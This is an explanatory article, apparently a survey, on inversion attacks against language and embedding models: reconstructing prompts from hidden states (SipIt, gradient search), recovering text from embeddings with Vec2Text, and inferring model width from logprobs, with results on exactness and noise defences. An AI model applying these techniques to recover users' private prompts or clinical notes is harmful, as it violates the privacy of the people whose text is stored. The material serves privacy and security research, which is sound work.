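# Recovering hidden model state and inputs from outputs, embeddings and logits

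## What a language model computes and what outsiders can see

A language model is a program that continues text. It converts the words it receives into vectors (lists of numbers), transforms those vectors through many layers, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Companies that sell access to these models usually show outsiders only the written answer and sometimes a few of the probabilities. Other models produce a single vector that represents a whole document, and companies store millions of these vectors.

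Inversion means reconstructing an input from something computed from it. In the best published cases, it recovers the original text word for word. Related methods recover facts about a model that its developer never published, such as the width of its layers. These methods worry people who store private documents as vectors or put confidential instructions in front of a user's text. They also interest outside auditors, who want to check which model a company is actually serving.

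### From a prompt to the next token

A language model given the prompt "The ferry leaves at" first splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up its input and output. This prompt probably has four. Every token comes from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and has a vector that the model looks up. Each layer of the model then updates the vector at every position, using the current vectors at that position and the ones before it, so the vector at "at" gradually picks up information from "ferry" and "leaves". The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. A model with 32 layers computes 128 hidden states for these four tokens.

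The one that directly determines the next token is the final hidden state, h, which the last layer before the output produces at the last position. The model multiplies it by the output matrix W:

z = Wh

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so z has one entry for each token, called its logit or raw score. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) report in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that h has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries in the LLaMA models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and that GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000. W therefore typically maps a few thousand numbers to tens of thousands, so all of a model's logit vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace, whose dimension reveals the model's width.

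Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where n is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "noon", "six" and "dawn", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the probabilities come to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Now add 5 to every logit. The exponentials of 7, 6 and 5 are far larger (1,096.6, 403.4 and 148.4), but each has grown by the same factor, exp(5), and so has their sum. The division gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 again.

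This property is called shift invariance, and it limits what probabilities can reveal. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes it geometrically, with softmax mapping all the points on one diagonal line in logit space to the same probability distribution. Someone who sees only the probabilities cannot tell whether the logits were 2, 1, 0 or 7, 6, 5. However, the probabilities preserve the gaps between the logits. Their logarithms, the logprobs, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are spaced 1 apart, just as the logits are. Subtracting the average from any of these three lists gives 1, 0, −1. A full set of logprobs therefore determines the logits up to one unknown constant.

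Finally, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the computation again for the next token. If it draws "noon", the user sees "noon", but the probabilities, the logits and h stay on the server unless the provider chooses to return some of them.

### One vector for a whole text

An embedding model also starts with tokens and layers of hidden states, but it then reduces the hidden states to a single vector, the embedding, instead of predicting the next word. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes two common ways to do this. The model can keep the hidden state at the last position or average the hidden states over all positions. Either way, a five-word sentence and a full paragraph produce vectors of the same length. Developers often train these models on pairs of related texts, such as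 a sentence and the one that follows it, so that related texts have embeddings close together and unrelated texts have embeddings further apart.

Embeddings are useful for search because texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. A hospital could embed each of its clinical notes once and store the vectors. It could then embed a doctor's question and find the notes with the nearest vectors, even if they share hardly any words with the question. Companies also use this kind of search to give documents to a language model, with software that pastes the nearest matches into the prompt.

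Many data owners store their embeddings in a database rented from an outside host. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement in which the owner sends the host only embeddings, and the host answers a search with the index number of the matching document. Song and Raghunathan had warned three years earlier against assuming that an embedding is safe because it is "simply a vector of real numbers", so withholding the text may not protect privacy as it appears to.

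### Levels of access

How much an outsider can reconstruct depends heavily on what they can see. The table is ordered from most to least access. Embeddings don't quite fit this order because they usually come from a separate model.

| What the outsider sees | Who typically has it |
|---|---|
| Weights and activations, including every hidden state | The developer, whoever operates the servers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
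| Embeddings | Customers of an embedding service, the host of their vector database, and anyone who copies that database |
| Logprobs for the full vocabulary | In practice, people who run the model themselves |
| The top few logprobs, with logit bias | Paying API customers, for some models |
| One logprob per produced token | API customers, for a few models |
| Text only | Chat users, and API customers of several recent flagship models |

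Other programs send requests to a model through its API. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned every logit. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this is probably because a full output is a long list to send for each token. They suggest providers may also fear abuse, because a rival can train a copy of the model on full outputs.

Commercial APIs have given outsiders a limited view of a model's computation. According to the *Create chat completion* page of OpenAI's API reference, a customer can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their logprobs. The page also documents logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the customer adds to the logits of chosen tokens. Support for these settings varies by model.

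A window of 20 tokens shows very little of a 100,000-token vocabulary. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes monitoring models by tracking the logits of words that signal refusal or compliance. In a simulation of a 20-token window, only 2 to 3% of the refusal words and 1.5 to 2.6% of the compliance words appeared. Users can recover some of the missing logits with logit bias, which raises an unlisted token into the window by a known amount that they then subtract. The remaining constant offset can be ignored because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

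An outsider who gets only one logprob per generated token learns how likely that token was, but not how likely each alternative was. Developers reported this in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, when some GPT-5 models returned a logprob for the sampled token and an empty list of alternatives. It looks more like a fault than a policy, since one user later reported in the thread that a model that had been failing now worked.

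Text-only access is at least partly a policy, and it has been spreading. Google introduced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Later J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum why the newer models returned none. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. OpenAI makes logprob access depend on reasoning, the text a model generates for itself before it answers. Its guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop logprob requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which is possible on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

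*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), a study of what sways the decisions of AI agents, obtained usable logprobs from only two of the closed models it tried, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The other closed endpoints either rejected the request or answered without logprobs. The study used the logprob of "yes" minus the logprob of "no", which equals the difference between their logits. Methods that depend on logprobs and worked on the APIs of 2023 and 2024 may be unusable on some of today's strongest models.

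Papers on all of these levels describe themselves as "black-box", so a result for black-box access does not necessarily apply to a chat window. The term means only that the outsider can send inputs and see outputs without seeing weights or hidden states. For Song and Raghunathan, it meant being able to embed any text. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), the auditor submits a text and gets back the probability of each of its tokens in context. Some closed APIs provide less than this, reporting logprobs only for tokens that the model itself generated.

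### What an outsider can recover

The most obvious target is the input, such as a prompt, an operator's hidden instructions or a stored medical note. Recovering even part of it can harm the people who wrote the text or appear in it. Song and Raghunathan identified who wrote a text from its embedding, after training on just 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author.

An outsider may also want to recover the hidden state h, which is far more compact than the full list of logits and which they can use to try to reconstruct the input. Anyone who knows W and has enough of the logits can in principle solve z = Wh for h.

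Outsiders may also try to recover facts about the model itself that the developer wants to keep secret, such as its hidden dimension (the number of entries in h), the contents of W, or whether the provider has quietly replaced one version with another. An attempt to recover the input can start from a single output, but measuring the hidden dimension requires comparing the outputs for a large number of prompts, regardless of their content.

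Attempts to recover the input are the oldest of these. Researchers have been inverting neural networks since the 1980s, and the modern work began with images. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) reconstructed images from the internal layers of image-recognition networks. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) trained a second network to reconstruct the image, and recovered its colours and rough contours from only the classifier's predicted class probabilities. Most of that information was in the small probabilities outside the top five, so it matters whether an API returns all of its logprobs or only the largest.

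Text took longer to recover. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan recovered 50 to 70% of the input words from sentence embeddings, but not their order. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) fed the embedding to a text-generating model and obtained whole sentences close in meaning to the originals. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras and Aslanidis, 2025) reproduced the finding on several embedding models. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced Vec2Text, which recovered many short texts exactly.

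### Measuring a reconstruction

Researchers use four metrics to measure how close in meaning a recovered text is to the original. For example, a hospital note might read "Anna Keller was admitted on Monday with chest pain and a fever", and an inverter (a model trained to perform inversion) might return "Anna Kessler was admitted on Monday with chest pain and a fever". For simplicity, we count each of the twelve words as one token.

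Exact match is the share of texts that come back completely right. This one did not, so it counts as zero.

Token F1 compares the two sets of tokens and ignores their order. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the reconstruction occurs in the original) and recall (how much of the original occurs in the reconstruction). Both are 11 out of 12 here, so the F1 is 0.92, or 92 on the 100-point scale that papers often use.

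BLEU, a measure from machine translation, does reward order. It counts how many single words, pairs, triples and runs of four in the reconstruction also occur in the original: 11 of 12, 9 of 11, 8 of 10 and 7 of 9. The geometric mean of those fractions gives a BLEU of about 83. (BLEU also penalises reconstructions that are too short, which does not matter here.)

If the inverter had got the name right but written "the fever" instead of "a fever", the exact match would still be zero, the F1 would still be 92 and the BLEU would still be 83. All three metrics give a harmless change of article the same score as naming the wrong patient.

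Cosine similarity measures the angle between the embeddings of the original and the reconstruction, with 1 meaning that they point the same way. Two sentences about a feverish woman with chest pain will normally score very high, even if they give her different surnames. In one clinical note, Vec2Text reconstructed "Rhona Arntson" as "Rhona Arpson" and got most of the words around the name right. On passages averaging about 81 tokens, its reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of 0.99, but only 8% of them matched the original exactly.

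Cosine similarity can also be high when a reconstruction is poor. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to guess hidden prompts from lists of the most likely next tokens. The guesses had a BLEU score of 6 and no exact matches, yet their average cosine similarity to the true prompts was 0.79. A score of 0.9 in this literature is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Exact match, in contrast, can understate a leak. A reconstruction that garbles the symptoms and the weekday but keeps "Anna Keller" scores zero, even though it reveals to a stranger who was in hospital.

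## Recovering text from a model's internal activations

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved that under fairly general conditions a single hidden state determines the whole prompt. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the prompt exactly from a fuller set of states. Engineers who send hidden states between machines often treat them as safer than the original text, but someone who obtains enough of these states may be able to recover that text.

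### Why different prompts give different states

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Squaring is not injective on the integers, because 2 and −2 both give 4. The theorem is about the function that maps a prompt to the hidden state at its last position. If training starts from random weights, then with probability one this function is injective, so no two prompts share that state.

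Many people first thought this claim had to be wrong. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, describes thousands of users posting ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly disproved it. Many different prompts, after all, produce the answer "yes". Transformers also have many parts that are not injective, such as normalisation, which discards a vector's average and overall size.

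Neither fact contradicts the theorem. The model computes the answer "yes" from the hidden state, and many different states can make "yes" the most likely token. A part of the model that merges some vectors makes prompts indistinguishable only if those vectors come from actual prompts. Vocabulary and prompt length are both limited, so there are finitely many prompts, and their vectors are scattered through a space with infinitely many points. They are like the list 1, 2, 5 in the squaring example, where no two numbers have the same square.

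The proof keeps the prompts fixed and varies the weights. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, u and v, and reads two tokens, each represented by a number. Its state is u times the first number plus v times the second. The prompts (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the states u + 2v and 2u + v, which are equal only if u = v. If we plot every possible pair of weights as a point on a plane, the pairs that make the two states equal lie on one line. A line has zero area (in mathematical terms, measure zero), so a random point has zero probability of landing on it.

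In a real transformer the collisions form a more complicated set, but the same reasoning works. Matrix products, softmax, normalisation and the usual activation functions are all real-analytic, meaning that a power series gives their exact values near any point. Combining real-analytic functions produces another one, so the squared distance between two prompts' states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero.

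Nikolaou and colleagues therefore only need to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, they switch off all the layers and give those two tokens different vectors. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position picks up information from where the prompts differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights for which at least one pair collides also has measure zero.

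That covers a model before training, but the probability of a collision also stays at zero after any finite number of training steps. The paper shows this follows because a step of gradient descent cannot collapse a region of weight space that has volume onto a set that has none.

Most of the assumptions are mild. The model must be a decoder-only transformer (the standard design for chatbots, in which each position uses only itself and earlier positions), and its activation functions must be real-analytic, as they were in all 18 models surveyed. Two other assumptions matter more. The proof covers plain gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, but developers usually train large models with Adam, an optimiser that uses running averages of past gradients. The proof also assumes a learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2, whereas Llama and Mistral encode position by rotating vectors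 inside the attention layers. There is no obvious reason why either difference would create collisions, but for most current models the evidence against collisions is experimental.

### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two other large text collections and a collection of Python code. They recorded the state at the last position of each prompt and compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. The abstract mentions six models without naming them, probably the six in the main plot: GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, and the 1, 4 and 12 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3. The paper also reports results for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories-33M.

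They found no collisions, counting two states as a collision if they were within one millionth of each other. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. For Mistral-7B, the distances were 0.002 and 1.27. The closest pairs they inspected in these two models came from nearly identical pieces of Python code, typically differing only in a few blank lines at the end.

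A random sample contains few near-duplicates, so the researchers also searched where collisions seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They again found no collisions. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs per model. That fits Gemma, but GPT-2's vocabulary is about a fifth as large and would give far fewer.

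Another test addresses the objection about identical answers. It placed 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was always "dog", but in Mistral-7B the two closest final states were still 3.5 apart.

### Reconstructing a prompt one token at a time

SipIt uses the fact that a hidden state depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. Suppose someone has the four hidden states that one layer computed for "The ferry leaves at". The first state depends only on "The", so they can run each token in the vocabulary through the model up to that layer and see which one reproduces it. They can then find the second token by trying "The" followed by each candidate until "The ferry" reproduces the second state. Each position needs at most one pass through the vocabulary. A 20-token prompt to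 GPT-2 therefore takes about a million tests at worst, while the number of possible prompts is around 10^94.

SipIt needs the hidden state at every position of one known layer and the model's weights up to that layer, but no training data. To save time, it uses gradients to estimate which candidates are most promising and tries those first.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Ten were random strings of tokens, so the method did not depend on predictable text. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. An adapted version of HardPrompts, an older method that uses gradients to search for prompts, recovered nothing. SipIt also recovered every test prompt from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in an average of 73 and 345 seconds. Llama took longer partly because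 its vocabulary is four times as large as Mistral's.

In the slightly earlier *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from the hidden states of several open-weight models with nearly perfect accuracy. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, that attack also goes through the prompt in order, but it ranks candidates with a language model and does not guarantee exact recovery.

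### Searching with gradients

Other methods search among continuous vectors and convert them to tokens only at the end. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) applies this approach to GPT-2 Small. For each position, the program starts with an arbitrary input vector and adjusts it in small steps to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one. It then takes the tokens whose vectors are nearest to the adjusted vector, checks them against the observed state and commits to one.

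With Słowikowski and Majewski's baseline settings, the method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With a longer list of candidates and a longer search, it recovered 97.5% of a smaller set of 200. They credit the longer list, because the right token was usually near the top even when the method ranked a wrong one first. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the continuous method recovered at most 96% and took about 31 seconds per token.

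The mistakes were mostly on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Of 542 failures, 417 were on tokens that begin with a space, which in GPT-2 usually mark the start of a word. The paper suggests that the vectors of common words are crowded together, so a small error in the search lands on a neighbour. However, these are counts rather than failure rates, and tokens of this kind make up most of ordinary English, so some of the pattern is due to their frequency. Names, technical terms and digits were recovered almost perfectly. If that holds for larger models, the search would correctly recover most of the words that make a leak harmful.

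An attacker can also detect a failed reconstruction by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the resulting states with the observed ones. The total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct reconstructions than for incorrect ones. A wrong token also disrupts the search at every later position, so the mismatch jumps at the first error.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, worked with larger models and searched for all the tokens of a prompt at once. They tested 479 short prompts on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, using one method for the shallow layer and another for the deeper ones:

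| Layer (of 32) | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Despite the results in the table, the text is probably still there in layer 32, but it is harder to find by searching for every token at once. On GPT-2 Small, SipIt's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last, and the distances between prompts usually grew with depth, which suggests that the text does not gradually disappear. Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to their optimiser, since gradients can become enormous when they pass back through many layers.

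Dong and colleagues also reconstructed long prompts. They recovered a 4,112-token medical query from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 of 86.9. None of their long reconstructions from that model was completely right, and some errors changed the meaning, as when "friend" became "boyfriend". On Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, they exactly recovered 64% of the long prompts in one set.

They also trained an inverter without using the target model's weights, on pairs of texts and hidden states collected from that model. When short prompts resembled its training data, it recovered 61% of them exactly. On another set of longer prompts, averaging 177 tokens, it recovered none exactly, though its F1 was still 73.

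### Does a unique answer mean a leak?

The title of Nikolaou and colleagues' paper presents invertibility as a consequence of injectivity. But even if a state determines its prompt in theory, the prompt could stay private in practice for several reasons.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Its proof relies on collisions having measure zero, and the finite set of numbers a computer can store also has measure zero, so the argument does not carry over. For long prompts, collisions must exist. Llama-3-8B's final hidden state has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits per entry it can take at most 2^65,536 different values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 2^67,900 possible prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share exactly the same final state.

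Almost all of those prompts are gibberish, and the authors reply that in practice the rounding is tiny compared with the distances they measured. This seems right for the prompts people actually write. The counting argument also doesn't apply to SipIt, which only has to distinguish 128,000 candidates at each position.

Quantisation, which operators use to save memory, is a coarser kind of rounding. The SipIt paper reports no collisions in tests on models with weights reduced to 8 or 4 bits, and SipIt still recovered every test prompt from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also states that quantisation more than doubles the smallest distance between states, but its own figures for 4-bit Llama and Mistral show increases of only 79% and 54%. More importantly, the tests rounded the weights and do not measure what happens when an operator rounds the hidden states themselves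 before sending them, which would remove information more directly.

Deliberately adding enough noise to the activations might prevent recovery. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still works if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. If those states are 0.02 apart, noise below 0.01 cannot cause a mistake. A defender can add more noise than this, and the proof does not guarantee recovery in that case.

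A defender who adds noise also harms the model, because its remaining layers have to work with the noisy states. When Dong and colleagues added noise to Llama-3-8B's input vectors, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns about 25%, fell below 40% before the reconstructions got noticeably worse. Noise strong enough to stop their trained inverter reduced the model to guessing. They judged these reconstructions largely by cosine similarity, a forgiving measure, so the tests may overstate how much survived the noise. Their gradient-based search was much more fragile and failed even at the lowest noise level they tried on the hidden states.

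The biggest gap is that, under the theorem, the last position's hidden state is enough to determine the prompt, but SipIt needs the states at all positions to find it. With only the last state, an attacker cannot check the first token before guessing the second, and would have to search roughly 10^94 possibilities for a 20-token prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues call an efficient algorithm for this case "nontrivial" and leave it to future work. Someone who has calculated a single final hidden state from an API's logprobs therefore cannot simply run SipIt on it.

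The paper nevertheless describes hidden states as "the prompt in disguise" and argues that data-protection law should treat them like the text. The Hamburg data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data, but the paper points out that this reasoning does not cover states computed from a user's prompt. The paper's argument is convincing for a full set of states from a model with public weights, but weaker for one isolated vector.

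### Who sees activations

Inverting hidden states is a privacy risk when someone shares the hidden states instead of the text to keep the text private. A company that runs a chatbot already has the prompt, so it does not need to invert them.

One such case is split inference, in which a phone or a hospital's own computer runs the first few layers and sends the resulting states to a server, which runs the rest. A small device may be able to run only one or two layers, the depth at which Dong and colleagues had the most success. In a related setup, several machines with different owners each run some of the layers. One such system, Petals, requires each server to have access to all of the model's weights, so a curious participant may have everything needed to run SipIt.

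In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) tested three kinds of attacker in this setting. Two reconstructed prompts with over 90% accuracy. The third, who could make few queries and had no data to train on, typically got above 50%.

A company might give an outside safety auditor access to a model's hidden states but not to the prompts, since researchers have found that the states can be used to detect when the model is making a factual error or responding to a malicious request. Dong and colleagues warn that such an auditor could store the states and later invert them to recover the prompts. Their inverter doesn't need the model's weights, but to train it, the auditor would have to collect hidden states for the auditor's own texts.

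Customers who rent computing power to run an open-weight model may want to hide their prompts from the host. Full encryption is very slow, so some schemes let the host compute on hidden states whose values have been shuffled. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) notes that the designers of these schemes rely on the enormous number of possible orderings. But an attacker may not need to find the right ordering, because shuffling a state doesn't change the result of sorting it. For example, the values 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8 sort to −1.2, 0.3, 0.8 whatever order they start in. The attacker can sort the state that each candidate token would produce and compare it with the observed state, also sorted. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an earlier attack that compared sorted values in this way.

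Thomas and colleagues found that their attack also worked against several defences based on shuffling and noise. In *Cascade*, they instead propose dividing the tokens among several parties, so that no single machine holds the full sequence of states.

Servers also store activations between requests in a KV cache, which holds the vectors that a model's attention layers have computed for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites the KV-Cloak study, which showed that a provider holding this cache for a single layer can recover the user's prompt. Scrambling the cache has not always prevented this. In November 2026, *When Shuffling Fails* recovered every token and how often it occurred from obfuscated caches by exploiting the reuse of the same scrambling on repeated text. It then used a language model to work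 out the order of the tokens within each block.

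## Recovering text from embeddings when the embedding model can be queried

SipIt can check each token of a prompt against that token's hidden state. But someone who steals the embedding of a hospital note has only one vector, so they have to guess and check the whole note at once.

Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, starts with a poor guess and improves it over many rounds. It doesn't need the embedding model's weights. It does need a way to embed new texts with the same model, which any paying customer of a commercial embedding service has. (Later attacks, the subject of the next section, manage with less.)

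### Why nobody can try every text

Call the embedding model φ, the original text x and its embedding e, so that e = φ(x). An attacker who has e and can query φ is looking for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to e:

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x′), e), over all possible texts x′

"Arg max" means the text that gives the highest value, rather than the value itself. If the cosine similarity is exactly 1, the attacker has found the original, unless some other text has the same embedding. Morris and colleagues assume that such collisions are rare enough to ignore. The injectivity proof for language models doesn't establish this, because it concerns the last hidden state of a decoder-only model, and many embedding models average over all positions. The evidence for the assumption is experimental. In a sample of 1,000 reconstructions, very few had an embedding close to the target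 but the wrong words. Some members of the team had already shown that two texts can have similar embeddings without sharing any words, but there was no sign that Vec2Text encountered such pairs.

An attacker who applied the formula directly would have to embed every possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^144 texts that are 32 tokens long.

An embedding has more than enough bits to distinguish every possible 32-token text. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, a 2024 article by Jack Morris for general readers, calculates that a typical embedding has 768 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits in total. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 480 bits. But the embedding model may not preserve the wording, because its layers discard information, for example by setting every negative number to zero. Even if the embedding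 does determine the text, the attacker still has to find it among the 10^144 possible texts.

### Guessing and correcting

Morris and colleagues first train a language model to write out a text from its embedding, using millions of texts paired with their embeddings. These pairs are cheap to produce, since in 2023 OpenAI charged about $35 to embed five million passages of 70 tokens each. The model learns p(x | e), the probability of each text x given the embedding e. Most of the searching happens during training, so the trained model can produce a guess immediately.

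That first guess is usually poor. On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the guesses had a BLEU score of 32 and none was exactly right. According to The Gradient, the guesses capture what a text is about and some of its words, but not their order. They were still much better than those from the earlier methods of Song and Raghunathan and of Li, Xu and Song, neither of which scored above 1 on the same passages.

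The attacker then embeds the guess and compares the result with the target. A wrong guess normally has a slightly different embedding, and the difference between the two vectors contains more information than their cosine similarity. Suppose embeddings had only two entries and the target was (0.80, 0.60). Guesses with the embeddings (0.60, 0.80) and (0.94, 0.35) both have a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the target, so the attacker cannot tell them apart by that score. Subtracting each one from the target gives (0.20, −0.20) and (−0.14, 0.25). These differences point in almost opposite directions, so the two guesses need different corrections.

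A second language model, the corrector, makes the correction. Its input consists of the target embedding, the embedding of the current guess, the difference between them, and the words of the guess itself. It then writes a new version of the whole text. If xₜ is the guess after t rounds, the corrector computes

p(xₜ₊₁ | e, xₜ, φ(xₜ))

Morris and colleagues trained the corrector on the first model's guesses, each paired with the correct text. The corrector learns from these examples which changes in wording go with which changes in the embedding, so nobody has to work out what the embedding's individual entries mean.

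The attacker embeds the corrected text, subtracts again, and repeats. The corrector was trained only to turn a first guess into the right answer, so it isn't obvious that it could improve its own output. The researchers found that the first guesses in the training data varied widely in how close they were to the target, which probably explains why it also works on later guesses.

Revising a single guess can still get stuck, so the full method adds beam search, which keeps several candidates at once. For example, the attacker might keep three texts and use the corrector to generate three revisions of each, then embed all nine and keep the three closest to the target embedding. Beam search is common in text generation, where the candidates are usually unfinished sentences. Here every candidate is a complete text, so the attacker can embed it and measure how close it is to the target.

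Both models are fairly small, with about 235 million parameters each, and the slowest training run took roughly two days on four graphics processors.

### One sentence through four rounds

The paper shows four rounds of the method on a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German artist. The first is the initial guess, and the next three are corrections.

| | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity |
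|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | |
| Round 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| Round 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Round 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Round 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The name was right from the start. By the second round the cosine similarity had reached 0.99, but the date was a week off and the town was wrong. After the third round every fact was right and only the comma after "August" was missing, which is enough to fail the exact match test.

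### Rounds, beam search and length

Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on two embedding models, the open-weight GTR-base and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The table gives the percentage of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly.

| | GTR-base, Wikipedia, 32 tokens | ada-002, web passages, about 32 tokens | ada-002, web passages, about 81 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
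| 1 correction | 0.0 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 corrections | 40.2 | 15.0 | 3.2 |
| 50 corrections | 40.6 | 14.8 | 3.4 |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 92.0 | 60.9 | 8.0 |

The 92% became the paper's headline. It is for short passages of the same kind that the inverter had trained on.

Most of the benefit of extra rounds of correction came early, and going from 20 to 50 made almost no difference. The average token F1 for GTR-base was 96 after 20 rounds, so a typical failure had only a couple of wrong tokens, or the right tokens in the wrong order. Beam search fixed many of these near misses. It more than doubled the share of exact matches for GTR-base and quadrupled it for ada-002 on the shorter passages. But beam search on the first guess, without any corrections, recovered just 1% of the Wikipedia passages.

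To test how much the method depends on embedding each new guess, the researchers trained another corrector that could revise its text but never saw the embedding of its latest attempt. After 50 rounds without beam search, it recovered 4.2% of the passages, against 52.0% for the normal version. The table above gives 40.6% for what looks like the same setup, so small differences between these figures may not mean much. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) tested a newer inverter that never embeds its guesses, using other embedding models. It recovered at most 13.1% of 32-token texts exactly, which Xiao attributes to the missing feedback.

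The quality of the first guess hardly matters. The researchers tried replacing the guess with random tokens, the word "the" repeated 32 times, and an unrelated sentence about a motorcycle. In each case the corrector recovered 50 to 52% of the passages within 20 rounds, about the same as when it started from a proper guess. This is good evidence that the wording comes from the embedding, because none of these starting points contains information about the original text.

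Longer texts are much harder to recover exactly. The exact-match rate fell from 60.9% at 32 tokens to 8.0% at 81 tokens, partly because an exact match requires every token to be right and a longer text has more of them. But if each token had the same independent chance of being right in both tests, the rate at 81 tokens would have been about 28%, so accuracy per token must have fallen as well. The reconstructions of the longer texts still had a token F1 of 84, which means that most of the words were recovered.

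Morris and colleagues found the same pattern on BEIR, a collection of search datasets that the inverter had not trained on. They exactly recovered 66% of questions from the website Quora, which were the shortest texts in the collection, averaging 16 tokens. BLEU fell from 95.5 on the Quora questions to 14.5 on news articles at 128 tokens, though the reconstructed articles still contained about half of the original words. Length was not the only factor, since two datasets that both averaged 95 tokens had BLEU scores of 33 and 47.

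The vector stays the same size however long the text is, so there must be a limit on the length of text that can be recovered. The Gradient leaves open where that limit lies. By simple counting, 24,576 bits could distinguish arbitrary strings of up to about 1,640 tokens. Real embeddings probably preserve much less, but 1,640 is so far above 81 tokens that Vec2Text's failures don't prove the wording is lost, and a better search might recover more of it.

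*ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested Vec2Text on long texts, using clinical trial summaries averaging 304 tokens. Reconstructions from the published version had a cosine similarity of only 0.70 to the originals. Further training on such summaries raised this to 0.77. The published version reached 0.82 without further training when the researchers embedded each section separately and joined the reconstructions. An organisation that splits its documents into short pieces before embedding them may therefore make them easier to reconstruct.

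### Names in clinical notes

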